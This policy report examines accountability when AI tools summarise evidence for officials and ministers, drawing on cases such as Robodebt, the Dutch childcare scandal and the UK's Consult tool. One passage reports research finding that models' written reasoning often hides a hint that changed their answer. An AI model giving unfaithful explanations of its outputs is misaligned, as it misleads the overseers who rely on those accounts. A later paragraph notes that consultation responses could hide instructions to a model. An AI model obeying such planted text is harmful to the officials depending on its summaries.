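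*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the existing law "patchy and confused" and recommended an AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. Such a law could cover decisions people make with algorithmic advice, but it could also copy the EU's exception for preparatory work.

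The staff time that safeguards take depends heavily on which duties apply. In the Home Office pilot, summaries saved 23 minutes per case, which would be about 3,800 hours over 10,000 cases. Adding a sentence about the tool to each decision letter and attaching the summary would use very little of that time. Suppose claimants could also ask a second official to read the whole file, which took two hours. If 500 asked, the reviews would take 1,000 hours and the department would keep most of the saving, but 1,900 requests would use all of it.

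Many asylum seekers would ask for a second reading, because they could be sent back to a country where they fear torture. A general right to one could therefore cost more than the software saves, although it might also prevent some appeals. The department could reduce the cost by offering a second reading only to claimants who identified a specific error or omission. Claimants would need to see the summary to find one, so the department would first have to show it to them, which would cost less than a second reading.

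## Can a parliament still get answers from a minister?

A member of parliament can ask the minister why she closed the rural clinic after software had filtered out the warning about the bridge, although data protection law gives nobody the right to ask. Under the doctrine of *ministerial responsibility*, a minister must answer to parliament for what her department does, whether or not she did it herself.

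### What a minister owes Parliament

A British minister has to inform Parliament about her department's work, explain its decisions and correct any false statement she has made. Under the Ministerial Code, the prime minister expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer her resignation. Ministers seldom resign over their officials' mistakes.

These duties require different knowledge. Suppose an MP asks whether anyone warned the ministry about the bridge. To inform him, the minister has to know what was in all the consultation responses, including those the filter rejected. To explain the closure, she has to know why the ministry went ahead despite the warning, which her briefing never mentioned. To correct a false answer, she has to find out that it was false.

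The Commons mainly demands honesty. The Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) quotes an earlier committee's statement that MPs expect "the truth as far as the Minister knows it". If officials search the filtered responses and find no mention of the bridge, the minister can tell MPs that nobody mentioned it and meet this standard, even though her answer is false. The filter that caused her mistake also makes it harder for her to discover it.

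Amber Rudd resigned as home secretary in April 2018 because she had wrongly told a committee of MPs that the Home Office had no targets for removing people who were in Britain illegally. She said she had not known about the targets and had not seen a memo mentioning them that officials had copied to her office. An official inquiry later found that her staff had not supported her properly.

MPs have few ways to make ministers answer accurately. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, Speakers of the Commons have generally been reluctant to judge whether a statement is accurate, and the parliamentary standards commissioner cannot investigate what ministers say in the chamber. Beyond the Vote (2026) records that the government told a committee in June 2026 that the contents of the Ministerial Code were a matter for the prime minister, not Parliament. MPs can still investigate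 a minister for contempt, but they usually have to rely on asking more questions and on bad publicity.

### What Robodebt's ministers knew

Officials filtered what ministers learned long before they had language models. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it equally over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would still count A$500 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and the government would demand money back unless she could disprove it.

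The law required officials to use what people had actually earned. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined the conduct of five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began. Together they show where the legal advice went:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
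| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law |
| February 2015 | Morrison authorised officials to develop the scheme |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approved it on the basis of a proposal that disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, after a senior official had misled his office |
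| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law |

The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew both that the scheme relied on averaging and that the department had advised this would require new legislation. The proposal for the cabinet committee then reversed that position without explanation. The Commission said Morrison was "not entitled without further question to rely upon" what the proposal said about the law (quoted in Crikey, an Australian news site). He rejected all the findings against him (The New Daily, 2023). The anti-corruption body concluded in 2026 that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but corrupt conduct is a narrower question than whether he should have asked why the legal position had changed.

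Officials had also misled others in government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the agency that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services as they prepared the proposal. It found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman two years later. It did not refer either of them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence, and it cleared the other three officials of corrupt conduct.

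The Royal Commission thought that if Christian Porter, a later minister, had promptly asked for the legal advice in early 2017, officials would probably have identified the problem and ended the Robodebt scheme. The advice was not hard to find. According to InQueensland (2023), the chief lawyer at the agency running the scheme learned of it from an email that March.

Another minister, Stuart Robert, publicly defended the scheme with statistics that the Royal Commission said he knew could not be right. He had told the inquiry that he was doing what a dutiful cabinet minister does. The Commission replied that "nothing compels Ministers to knowingly make false statements", in a passage read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

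So an accurate briefing would not always have been enough, because some ministers did not ask about, or did not admit, what they had reason to suspect. But a minister would find it harder to suspect that software had left something out. Morrison had two documents that contradicted each other, whereas the minister in the clinic example had only one briefing, and nothing in it looked wrong.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that, where officials have received legal advice on whether a proposal needs legislation, the proposal must state whether the government's own lawyers have reviewed and agreed with that advice. Readers can then see more easily when this step has been left out. The requirement would help less if a language model filled in this part of the proposal, since the model might write "no legislation required" whether or not anyone had asked a lawyer.

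### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not have told a parent why their application had been selected.

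Officials, not the software, decided how to treat those families. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature. They thought the law required this, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed. They also treated groups of parents as suspects because the parents had used the same childminding agency. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and some lost their homes.

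In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament did not see it until October 2020. Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages of blacked-out text.

The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary committee then questioned officials and ministers under oath, and in December 2020 it blamed the government, the courts and parliament itself for an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government.

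Under Papadopoulos's distinction between consequences and answerability, the resignations were a serious consequence but provided little answerability. A mother could not learn from them why officials had selected her or who had decided to reclaim the money. Parliament learned more from Palmen's memo, which showed that the tax authority had been clearly warned, and when.

Since July 2021, Dutch ministers have normally sent parliament the officials' memos behind a decision along with the bill or letter announcing it. MPs can see much of what a minister was told, which could help them scrutinise decisions shaped by algorithmic advice. But if software had summarised the evidence for a memo, MPs would still not see what it had left out.

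### Asking about AI in ministerial advice

In the spring of 2026, British MPs asked a series of government departments whether they had used AI to help draft policy or legislation in the past year. The replies are on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. In *Treasury* (2026), the minister Lucy Rigby said that officials used AI tools, along with other evidence, to produce policy drafts, but not to draft legislation. In *Ministry of Defence* (2026), Luke Pollard said that officials "may" use them for both, which does not show whether anyone had.

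Seema Malhotra said in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) that her department used AI for research and for arranging information into templates, but not to draft policy advice. This is a clear answer, but much of the filtering of information happens during research, so an official can write a briefing herself and still base it on facts that software selected.

Some replies avoided the question. Kanishka Narayan said in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) that ministers had not used AI to draft policy, although the MP had asked about the department. Andrew Western said in *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) that staff had access to tools that "may be used" and that ministers took all final decisions. Karin Smyth said in *Department of Health and Social Care* (2026) that there had not been time to reply before the parliamentary session ended.

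Most of the replies assigned responsibility without explaining much. In *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026), Samantha Dixon said that a document's authors were "fully accountable" for its conclusions whether or not they had used AI. Kate Dearden said much the same in *Department for Business and Trade* (2026), adding that a human had to review the output. On legislation, Nick Thomas-Symonds said in *Cabinet Office* (2026) that officials mostly used AI to check and criticise drafts and that a lead human drafter remained responsible. An MP can learn from these replies who is responsible if a briefing is wrong, but not how anyone would discover the error.

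The MPs had asked a yes-or-no question, and a minister cannot describe every briefing in a paragraph, but two replies show that a short answer can be useful. When McGlone (2026) asked the leaders of Northern Ireland's government a similar question in *AQW 44967/22-27*, they replied that their department had used AI to draft and refine briefing materials and to help with research. In *Home Office* (2026), Sarah Jones said that officials must make it clear when they have used AI. If this rule covers briefings, ministers should know when AI has condensed the evidence and can at least ask what it left out.

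In late May, an MP asked about the accuracy of AI-drafted advice to ministers. Ian Murray replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), that the government gives officials guidance on prompting AI to draft such advice. They must read the draft to ensure it is accurate and relevant, and check that its sources are verified. His reply explains a procedure that mainly catches false statements. An official could verify every source in a briefing on the clinic and never learn about the bridge. Murray also did not say whether officials must tell the minister that AI wrote the first draft.

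AI may also help to draft the answers that ministers give to Parliament. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said in a reply reported by The New European that staff had AI tools to support this drafting. In February 2026 she added, in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), that the government did not collect data on how often staff used them.

Irish departments have a stricter rule. Civil servants may use certain AI tools but must not use them to generate answers to TDs, the members of the Irish lower house, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). This is more informative than saying that officials are responsible, because investigators could prove it false. It also means that a person should be able to explain the wording. But a civil servant could write an answer by hand from an AI summary of the file and still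 obey the rule.

The rule may be hard to keep as the number of questions grows. Irish TDs had asked more than 41,000 by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) links the rise to AI. *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) reports that the number in Britain doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that Commons clerks also blamed AI. If officials have to answer twice as many questions with the same staff, they have half as long for each, so they are more likely to rely on software or give a stock reply.

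Written questions are worth protecting because MPs get few chances to question ministers in person. One MP told a House of Commons committee that about 95% of their applications to ask an oral question failed, while a written question gets a reply on the record.

### Which consultations should the government abolish?

In March 2026 the British government said it would use an AI tool to find legal consultation duties that were slowing it down. Its press release, *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, said that a pilot had found 131 such duties in ten pieces of legislation. By September the tool had found about 7,000, according to *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, and senior ministers had told departments to cut unnecessary consultations. The attorney general, Lord Hermer, said in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that the Cabinet Office and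 the prime minister's office had built the tool, and that all departments should use it unless they had a good reason not to.

On 10 April an MP asked what human oversight there would be. Thomas-Symonds replied that AI tools were identifying statutory requirements to consult and that "Decisions remain the purview of ministers" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Consultation*, 2026). He gave the same two sentences when asked what criteria the AI would use to decide which duties to remove. He repeated the pilot's figure when asked for the evidence behind it, and said the process was still under way when asked how many duties would go. Only one of his replies to that day's questions added much, by revealing that all 131 duties came from existing Acts of Parliament.

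In his main answer, Thomas-Symonds said who will decide, but the MP had asked how. His answer fits two very different arrangements. The tool might list every duty and leave officials to judge which are excessive, or it might mark some as excessive and give ministers the marked list. His wording suggests the first, but according to the March press release, AI would identify "disproportionate" duties, which suggests the second.

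The difference matters because ministers cannot examine the whole list. At ten minutes each, 7,000 duties would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. Whoever or whatever shortens the list for ministers will strongly influence which duties they consider.

Finding the duties is a sensible use of the technology. Anyone can check a listed duty against the Act, and a duty that the tool misses stays in force. Removing a duty from an Act will usually require legislation, so MPs should have another chance to object. *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, an Institute for Government comment by Dzimwasha and Hodgkin, supports the review because many consultations have become box-ticking exercises. It also warns that the government could end up with too little scrutiny instead.

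### Software that reads what voters write

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its in-house AI team has built a tool, Consult, that lists the common themes in the responses and labels each response with the themes it contains. The policy team can edit the list before the labelling starts. Ministers get a count of how often each theme came up, and officials can look up the original responses. The Department for Transport has a similar tool, described in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*.

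The team measures Consult's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right (*P*) with the share of the right labels that it finds (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a reviewer thinks a response contains themes A, B and C, and Consult finds only A and B, precision (*P*) is 1, recall (*R*) is 2/3 and the score is 0.8. The evaluators treat the reviewer's labels as correct, though they acknowledge that reviewers often disagree.

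| | Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Consultation on disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Responses whose labels reviewers left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Labels reviewers added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Labels reviewers removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Typical (median) time per review | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

The Scottish figures come from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, and the others from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In both consultations, reviewers added labels at least twice as often as they removed them, so Consult was more likely to miss a theme than to assign one wrongly.

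The Incubator for AI reported that, in the disability consultation, Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other, since two reviewers' labels had an F1 score of only 0.710. But the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, which could produce this result even if Consult's labels were poor. If two reviewers each changed a quarter of the labels, independently and in different ways, each would agree with Consult 75% of the time but with each other only about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). A fairer test would have people label the responses without seeing Consult's labels.

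The evaluation found that Consult performed about equally well for people with and without disabilities, and that mistakes in its labels seldom changed the order of the most common themes. But the comparison of that order left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses. If only one resident out of 5,000 mentions that a bridge is about to close, the comparison would leave that theme out, although hers might be the most important response the ministry receives.

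Reviewers could flag a response that made a substantive point outside the listed themes. In the disability consultation, they flagged 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in the main review, or about 3,200. Someone could read those in 53 hours at a minute each, and might well find the bridge among them. Consult did not have the option to flag responses in that consultation. It did in the Scottish test, but it used the label 47 times while the reviewers used it 793 times. If officials stop reviewing every response to save time, they will lose most of the flags they could use to find such points.

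Governments also filter consultations by choosing what to ask, before any software reads the replies. The UK government did not ask for views on the most controversial part of its disability reforms, a plan to tighten eligibility for the Personal Independence Payment (PIP). A campaign website asked people what losing the payment would mean for them and sent in their replies. MPs forced the government to drop the plan in July 2025, before the Consult evaluation came out, so in that case voters got their views to ministers through Parliament without needing the consultation.

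### Committees and auditors

A parliamentary committee can pursue a vague answer better than an MP with a written question, because it can question the minister and her officials for hours and ask for documents. But British civil servants give evidence on their minister's behalf, and under government guidance they should not reveal the advice they gave her. A committee may therefore learn, for example, why the minister closed a clinic but not what her briefing left out.

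The usual reason for this secrecy is that officials would be less frank if they expected MPs to read their advice. That reason is weaker for a summary written by software, which has no career to protect. An official's instructions to the software might reveal her views, so a department could reasonably disclose the summary but withhold the instructions.

Committees have even less power over foreign suppliers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation. The committee eventually got internal Facebook documents by ordering an American software executive who was visiting London to hand them over. A committee could summon OpenAI's British staff to answer questions about the model behind the Home Office's asylum tools, but it could not compel the engineers in San Francisco to attend.

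Committees also have trouble making governments act. The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, made recommendations on the use of AI in government in 2025. In May 2026 the science department's top official told the committee that most of the deadlines under discussion had slipped (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). A plan to improve how departments buy AI, for instance, had moved from January to September. In Australia, a Senate committee published its final report on AI in November 2024. The Australian Government (2026) responded sixteen months later, in April 2026, by which time an agency could have replaced its model several times.

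Audit offices have more time and often more technical staff. Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to see departments' documents, but it cannot question the merits of policy objectives. It could examine whether a summarising tool was good value and how often it omitted something important, but not whether closing rural clinics was a good idea.

A right to see documents is not much use if officials hide the important one. In the Robodebt investigation, the Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice but not the instructions that officials had given the lawyers. Without the instructions, his staff could not see that the advice concerned essentially the same scheme. An auditor examining a summary would also need the original file, preferably from the computer system itself rather than from the officials under investigation.

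Auditors can also help stop a harmful system. Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud or error, and officials investigated many of those with the highest scores. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, partly because it used information about language skills. The city suspended the model later that year after this and other criticism. Journalists who later obtained the model found it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch.

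The Rotterdam model used a fixed list of about 300 facts about each person, so auditors could look for the suspicious ones. A language model that summarises files has no such list, so auditors would have to compare its summaries with the files. They can do this only if the department has kept both.

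## What records would show what the machine told the official?

An auditor can find out what the official missed by comparing the summary with the file behind it. That requires a *decision log*, a record of what a system received and produced in one decision. Governments mostly publish a *register*, a public list of the systems they use. The care-home applicant could learn from a register that software summarises applicants' files, which would give her a reason to ask for her own summary. With a log, she could see that the summary left out the inspector's second letter.

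### Britain's register

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that British public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on a central website. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months.

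Ministers have not always known the total. In November 2025, Ian Murray told an MP that there were "over 36" records (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The May count had mentioned a recent batch of 36, with 26 from central government and 10 from elsewhere, so he may have given the size of that batch instead of the total.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that advise officials as well as tools that automate decisions. One of its examples is a tool that summarises consultation responses for decision-makers, so the ministry that closed the rural clinic would have had to register its filter. But the policy does not cover civil servants' ad hoc use of tools such as Microsoft's Copilot to summarise meetings, or most models that support broad policy-making. If an official had pasted the responses into a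 general chatbot, the ministry might not have had to register anything, although the minister could have received the same briefing.

Departments may also leave out anything they could withhold under freedom of information law, such as details that would help people evade a fraud check. Under the policy, they should withhold a whole record only in unusual cases, for example when the tool's existence is secret. They should also avoid overusing commercial confidentiality as a reason for leaving things out.

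In June 2026, neither of the Home Office's asylum tools was in the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, according to Alsherif and Deen. Both seem to fall within its scope, because they condense evidence for people who decide claims, and the policy covers pilots as well as finished tools. The department had already published an evaluation of both, so secrecy can't explain their absence. The register includes a mortgage repayment calculator. It also includes a tool that summarises referrals, with links to the source material, for caseworkers deciding whether to bar someone from certain work, so an agency can evidently register a case-summarising tool without harm.

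The Home Office has been slow to publish other documents too. Norris's colleague Mike Tapp said in April 2026 that the department had not yet confirmed whether it would publish data protection assessments for the two tools.

The duty to register is government policy, not law. In a February 2026 reply on Parallel Parliament, Murray said that a team seeking funds for a tool within scope must commit to publishing a record before it gets the money. The guidance to departments, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. A team that answers "no" to this commitment must explain why, but is not automatically rejected. A department that adds a new instruction to software it already pays for may not need to ask for money.

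In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions which AI tools it planned to register. The department had not published any records, almost a year after the requirement to do so began. It refused to release the list on the grounds that it would publish the information eventually, "at a time of its own choosing". It had set no date, and some of the tools were already in use or close to going out to tender. The person went to the information commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) ordered the department to release the names, almost eight months after the request.

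Nobody in government has a complete count of the AI tools in use. Murray said in his February reply that no single compulsory system records them all, so MPs have to ask one department at a time. In November 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether departments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Chinese developers. Lilian Greenwood replied in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) that her department did not. In UK Parliament's *China* (2026), Uma Kumaran replied that the Foreign Office did not make such models available to staff "on our cloud platforms". Her answer does not rule out such a model running inside a product the department buys from a supplier.

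The same month, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check what AI generates. This may be why its minister could tell MPs only that officials "may" use AI to draft policy.

### Statements that could describe almost any agency

Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish a general statement about their use of AI. *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker from ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, lists 126 agencies, of which 112 have published a statement, 11 are exempt and three have yet to publish. That is much better coverage than Britain can demonstrate, but many of the statements contain little information.

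*APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025) traces single passages as they spread from an official template across dozens of statements, and it rates the health department's statement as 0% original. A template ensures that every agency covers the same subjects, so shared wording isn't a fault in itself. But nobody can learn how a particular agency reached a decision from a sentence that fits every agency.

Original wording can be just as uninformative. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* promises models that are "interpretable, fair, and free from bias". No large language model fits that description, but the statement names no tools, so nobody can check whether the department uses one.

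The industry department is more forthcoming, and says in its statement, in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, that it uses AI to prepare briefings and to draft recommendations for humans to consider. It adds that staff do not treat AI output as something "for decision-making", which is hard to reconcile with using AI to draft recommendations.

The tracker may be more useful than many of the statements. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* explains that the tracker saves a copy of each statement every day. The industry department's statement grew by more than 5,700 characters in August 2026, but a business refused a grant that March can still use the saved copies to see what the department was telling the public about AI at the time.

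The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. Like the British register, it has entries for individual systems, which are more useful to a parent or her lawyer than a statement about a whole agency. But even a perfect entry for the tax authority's risk model would not have shown why the model gave a particular mother's application a high score.

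Few parents would look for such an entry anyway. According to the Open Government Partnership, an international body, British research found that the public might not seek out algorithm records but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise them on its behalf. That finding concerns attitudes rather than actual use, but the people known to have used these sources are mostly specialists, such as the campaigners who noticed that the asylum tools were missing.

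### What a log of one decision would contain

A log has to let an outsider reconstruct what the official saw and what she did not. This table lists what it would need, with entries that the licensing authority might have kept for the care-home refusal:

| Record | Care-home refusal | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version, and how much randomness it allowed | Whether a later test uses the same system |
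| Instructions | A one-page limit, set by managers; "any safety problems on record", typed by the official | Who steered the summary |
| Source material | All 140 pages, as the model received them | Whether the letter reached the model |
| Material left out | The inspector's letter on page 130 | What the official could not learn from the summary |
| Output | The summary, with refusal listed first and already ticked | What the official saw |
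| Pages opened | The inspection report only | How far she checked |
| Edits | "Three safety breaches" changed to "unresolved safety failings" | Who chose the words of the refusal |
| Reasons for accepting or rejecting | "Breaches confirmed in inspection report" | What she thought she was relying on |

In this version the official added the word "unresolved" herself. She saw no repairs mentioned in the summary and assumed there had been none. Without the earlier draft, the applicant might reasonably have blamed the software for inventing the claim.

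The list of omitted material is the hardest part to produce. A search tool can record which documents it rejected, but a language model that reads a whole file doesn't record what it leaves out of its summary. A second program would have to pick out the pages that support nothing in the summary. That program could make mistakes, so the authority should check its results by hand for a sample of files.

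Keeping the text as the model received it matters because it shows whether the letter reached the model at all. If the letter was a faint scan, the software that converts images into text might have produced a blank page. The authority would then need better scanning, because new instructions for the model would not help.

With this log, the minister could truthfully tell the MP that the summary omitted the letter and the official did not open it. An auditor could search a year's refusals for other inspectors' letters that the summaries had omitted. The log would not show what the official was thinking while she had the inspection report open, so someone would still have to ask her.

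From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the authorities that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. For most of these systems, though, the Act does not specify that the log must include the prompt, the output or the material left out. Six months is also rather short, since the plaintiffs in the humanities grants case took longer than that to learn of ChatGPT's role.

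Keeping the model is harder than keeping the text, because suppliers withdraw old versions. The asylum tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. An authority's contract would have to require the supplier to keep the model available at least until the time for appeals had passed.

### Asking the model why

The model's explanation for leaving out the letter may have nothing to do with how it produced the summary, even if the explanation is sensible. For example, an authority might ask the model about the omission and add its answer to the log, which might be that the original inspection was more relevant to safety.

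In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, the reasoning gave a reader no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

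Another paper from the company that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal processing. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as school textbooks do. It had learned to explain addition as a separate skill from doing it.

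All these models are old, and newer ones may give more accurate explanations of their output. But an official would still need a way to tell an accurate explanation from one that only sounds right. The written reasoning is worth keeping because it sometimes reveals an influence that nobody suspected, but it belongs in the log as part of the output. To find the cause of the omission, the authority would do better to rerun the summary with the letter moved, which it can do only if it has kept the file, the instructions and the settings.

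### Requests for prompts and answers

In March 2025 *New Scientist* published Peter Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. His department said he did not use the software as a substitute for officials' advice.

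These questions were harmless, but the release showed that a conversation with a chatbot can fall under British freedom of information law in the same way as an email. The law covers recorded information that a public authority holds. The question matters as much as the answer because models tend to agree with a preference that the user has already stated, as Parikh found. An MP who saw only the model's endorsement of a project could not tell whether the minister had asked for one.

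The law does not help if nobody kept the conversation. Deleting information to avoid releasing it is an offence once someone has asked for it, but a chat that disappears after a week will usually be gone before anyone asks. Departments therefore need a rule about how long to keep these exchanges.

Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt it gives its summarising tool. The case for releasing this prompt is stronger than the case for releasing Kyle's questions, because the prompt applies to every interview the tool summarises. An instruction to "focus on events in the last five years" would work much like guidance telling caseworkers which evidence matters, and the Home Office publishes a good deal of its caseworker guidance.

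Secret guidance can be unlawful. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office for detaining foreign offenders under an unpublished policy that contradicted the published one. No court has decided whether a prompt counts as a policy, and officials who read the whole transcript are not bound by what the tool selects. But if the prompt included an instruction to leave out something important under the published guidance, claimants would have a good argument for seeing the prompt.

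### Candour, privacy and security

Ministers might ask fewer questions if they expected newspapers to publish them. A technology secretary who doesn't know what a technical term means ought to look it up, but he may hesitate if he expects journalists to mock him. He might also switch to an app on his own phone. Information about government business on a private phone can still fall under the law, but officials are much less likely to find it.

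Delaying publication would meet part of this concern. A department could publish a minister's exchanges with the machine a year after the decision, when they would be less embarrassing but she might still be in office. The ordinary rule for historical records moves them to the National Archives after about 20 years, by which time most of the people involved would have retired. For recent decisions on sensitive subjects, auditors could read the exchanges in confidence and report only whether the briefing had left out something that mattered. The public would have to trust the auditors, as it already does when the National Audit Office examines confidential contracts.

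Asylum logs could never be public, since they would contain accounts of torture and the names of relatives. That doesn't justify withholding a log from the claimant, who gave the information. The borders inspector could see a sample of the logs, and the Home Office could publish the failure rates.

Officials also have an interest in privacy. A log of the pages an official opened also shows how fast she works, and most asylum decision-makers already feel that managers put quantity first. Managers could easily use a log designed to catch careless reading to pressure officials into spending less time on each file. An authority could prevent this by barring line managers from seeing the reading times of individual staff.

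Security is a better argument for keeping the prompt secret in some systems than in others. Someone who knew the prompt of a consultation filter could write hundreds of responses to get through it, or hide instructions to the model inside them. An asylum claimant has less opportunity, because the Home Office conducts the interview and produces the transcript. If she learned that the tool looks for dates and places and gave more of them, the official would have more facts to check. Where the risk is real, the department could show the prompt to an inspector and publish a description of what the model is told to include.

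The records would need little storage. At 3,000 characters a page, the text of 70,000 interviews of 50 pages each comes to about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and the Home Office has to keep the transcripts in any case. Finding and checking records for release takes much more time than storing them. A British department can refuse a request if locating and extracting the information would take more than 24 hours of work. It could often refuse on those grounds if the prompts were scattered across thousands of staff accounts, but a log organised by case would let someone find the right entry in minutes. Large releases are also possible. In 2025 reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

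Defensive record-keeping is the hardest of these problems to solve. Once officials know that auditors will read their reasons, they may write whatever is easiest to defend, such as a pasted statement that "I considered the full file." If the log counts the pages an official opens, she can click through all 140 in two minutes without reading them. Recording the time she spends would reveal this, but only until she learned to leave the file open while doing something else.

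An authority can reduce this by automatically recording as much as possible and asking for written reasons only in a random sample of cases. A colleague could question the official about these cases the same week, while she still remembers the file. If she had pasted in a sentence saying she had considered everything, she would have to explain why the inspector's second letter had not changed her mind.

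## Who gets blamed, and who should be made answerable?

If a log showed that the care-home official never opened the inspector's second letter, her managers could blame only her. The log would also show that they had limited the summary to one page, but most people would find a missed letter easier to condemn than a formatting rule. She might lose her job over a refusal that the people who chose the tool could explain better than she could.

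### Passing the decision to someone else

People can escape a good deal of blame by handing over a decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, give nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the other three players. In another version, the first player could delegate to a die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

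| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The die gave less protection than a person did, but it still gave some. When the die was used, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points.

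Many players seem to have expected this. Only 17% of first players delegated to the second player when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when someone could. Delegating was also their most profitable choice. When other students played the game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the punishers did not begin to hold the first player more responsible.

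An official who takes advice still makes the decision herself, so she has not delegated anything. These results apply better to her managers, who delegated the decision to her and gave her a summarising tool and thirty files.

### Following or rejecting a machine's advice

People seem to punish selfishness slightly less when an adviser recommended it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked 633 Americans to judge people who had either kept 100 points or kept 60 and given 40 to a climate charity. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing someone who had kept everything without advice, 4.34 if an adviser had recommended keeping everything, and 6.12 if an adviser had recommended giving. Whether the adviser was a person or GPT-4 made no difference.

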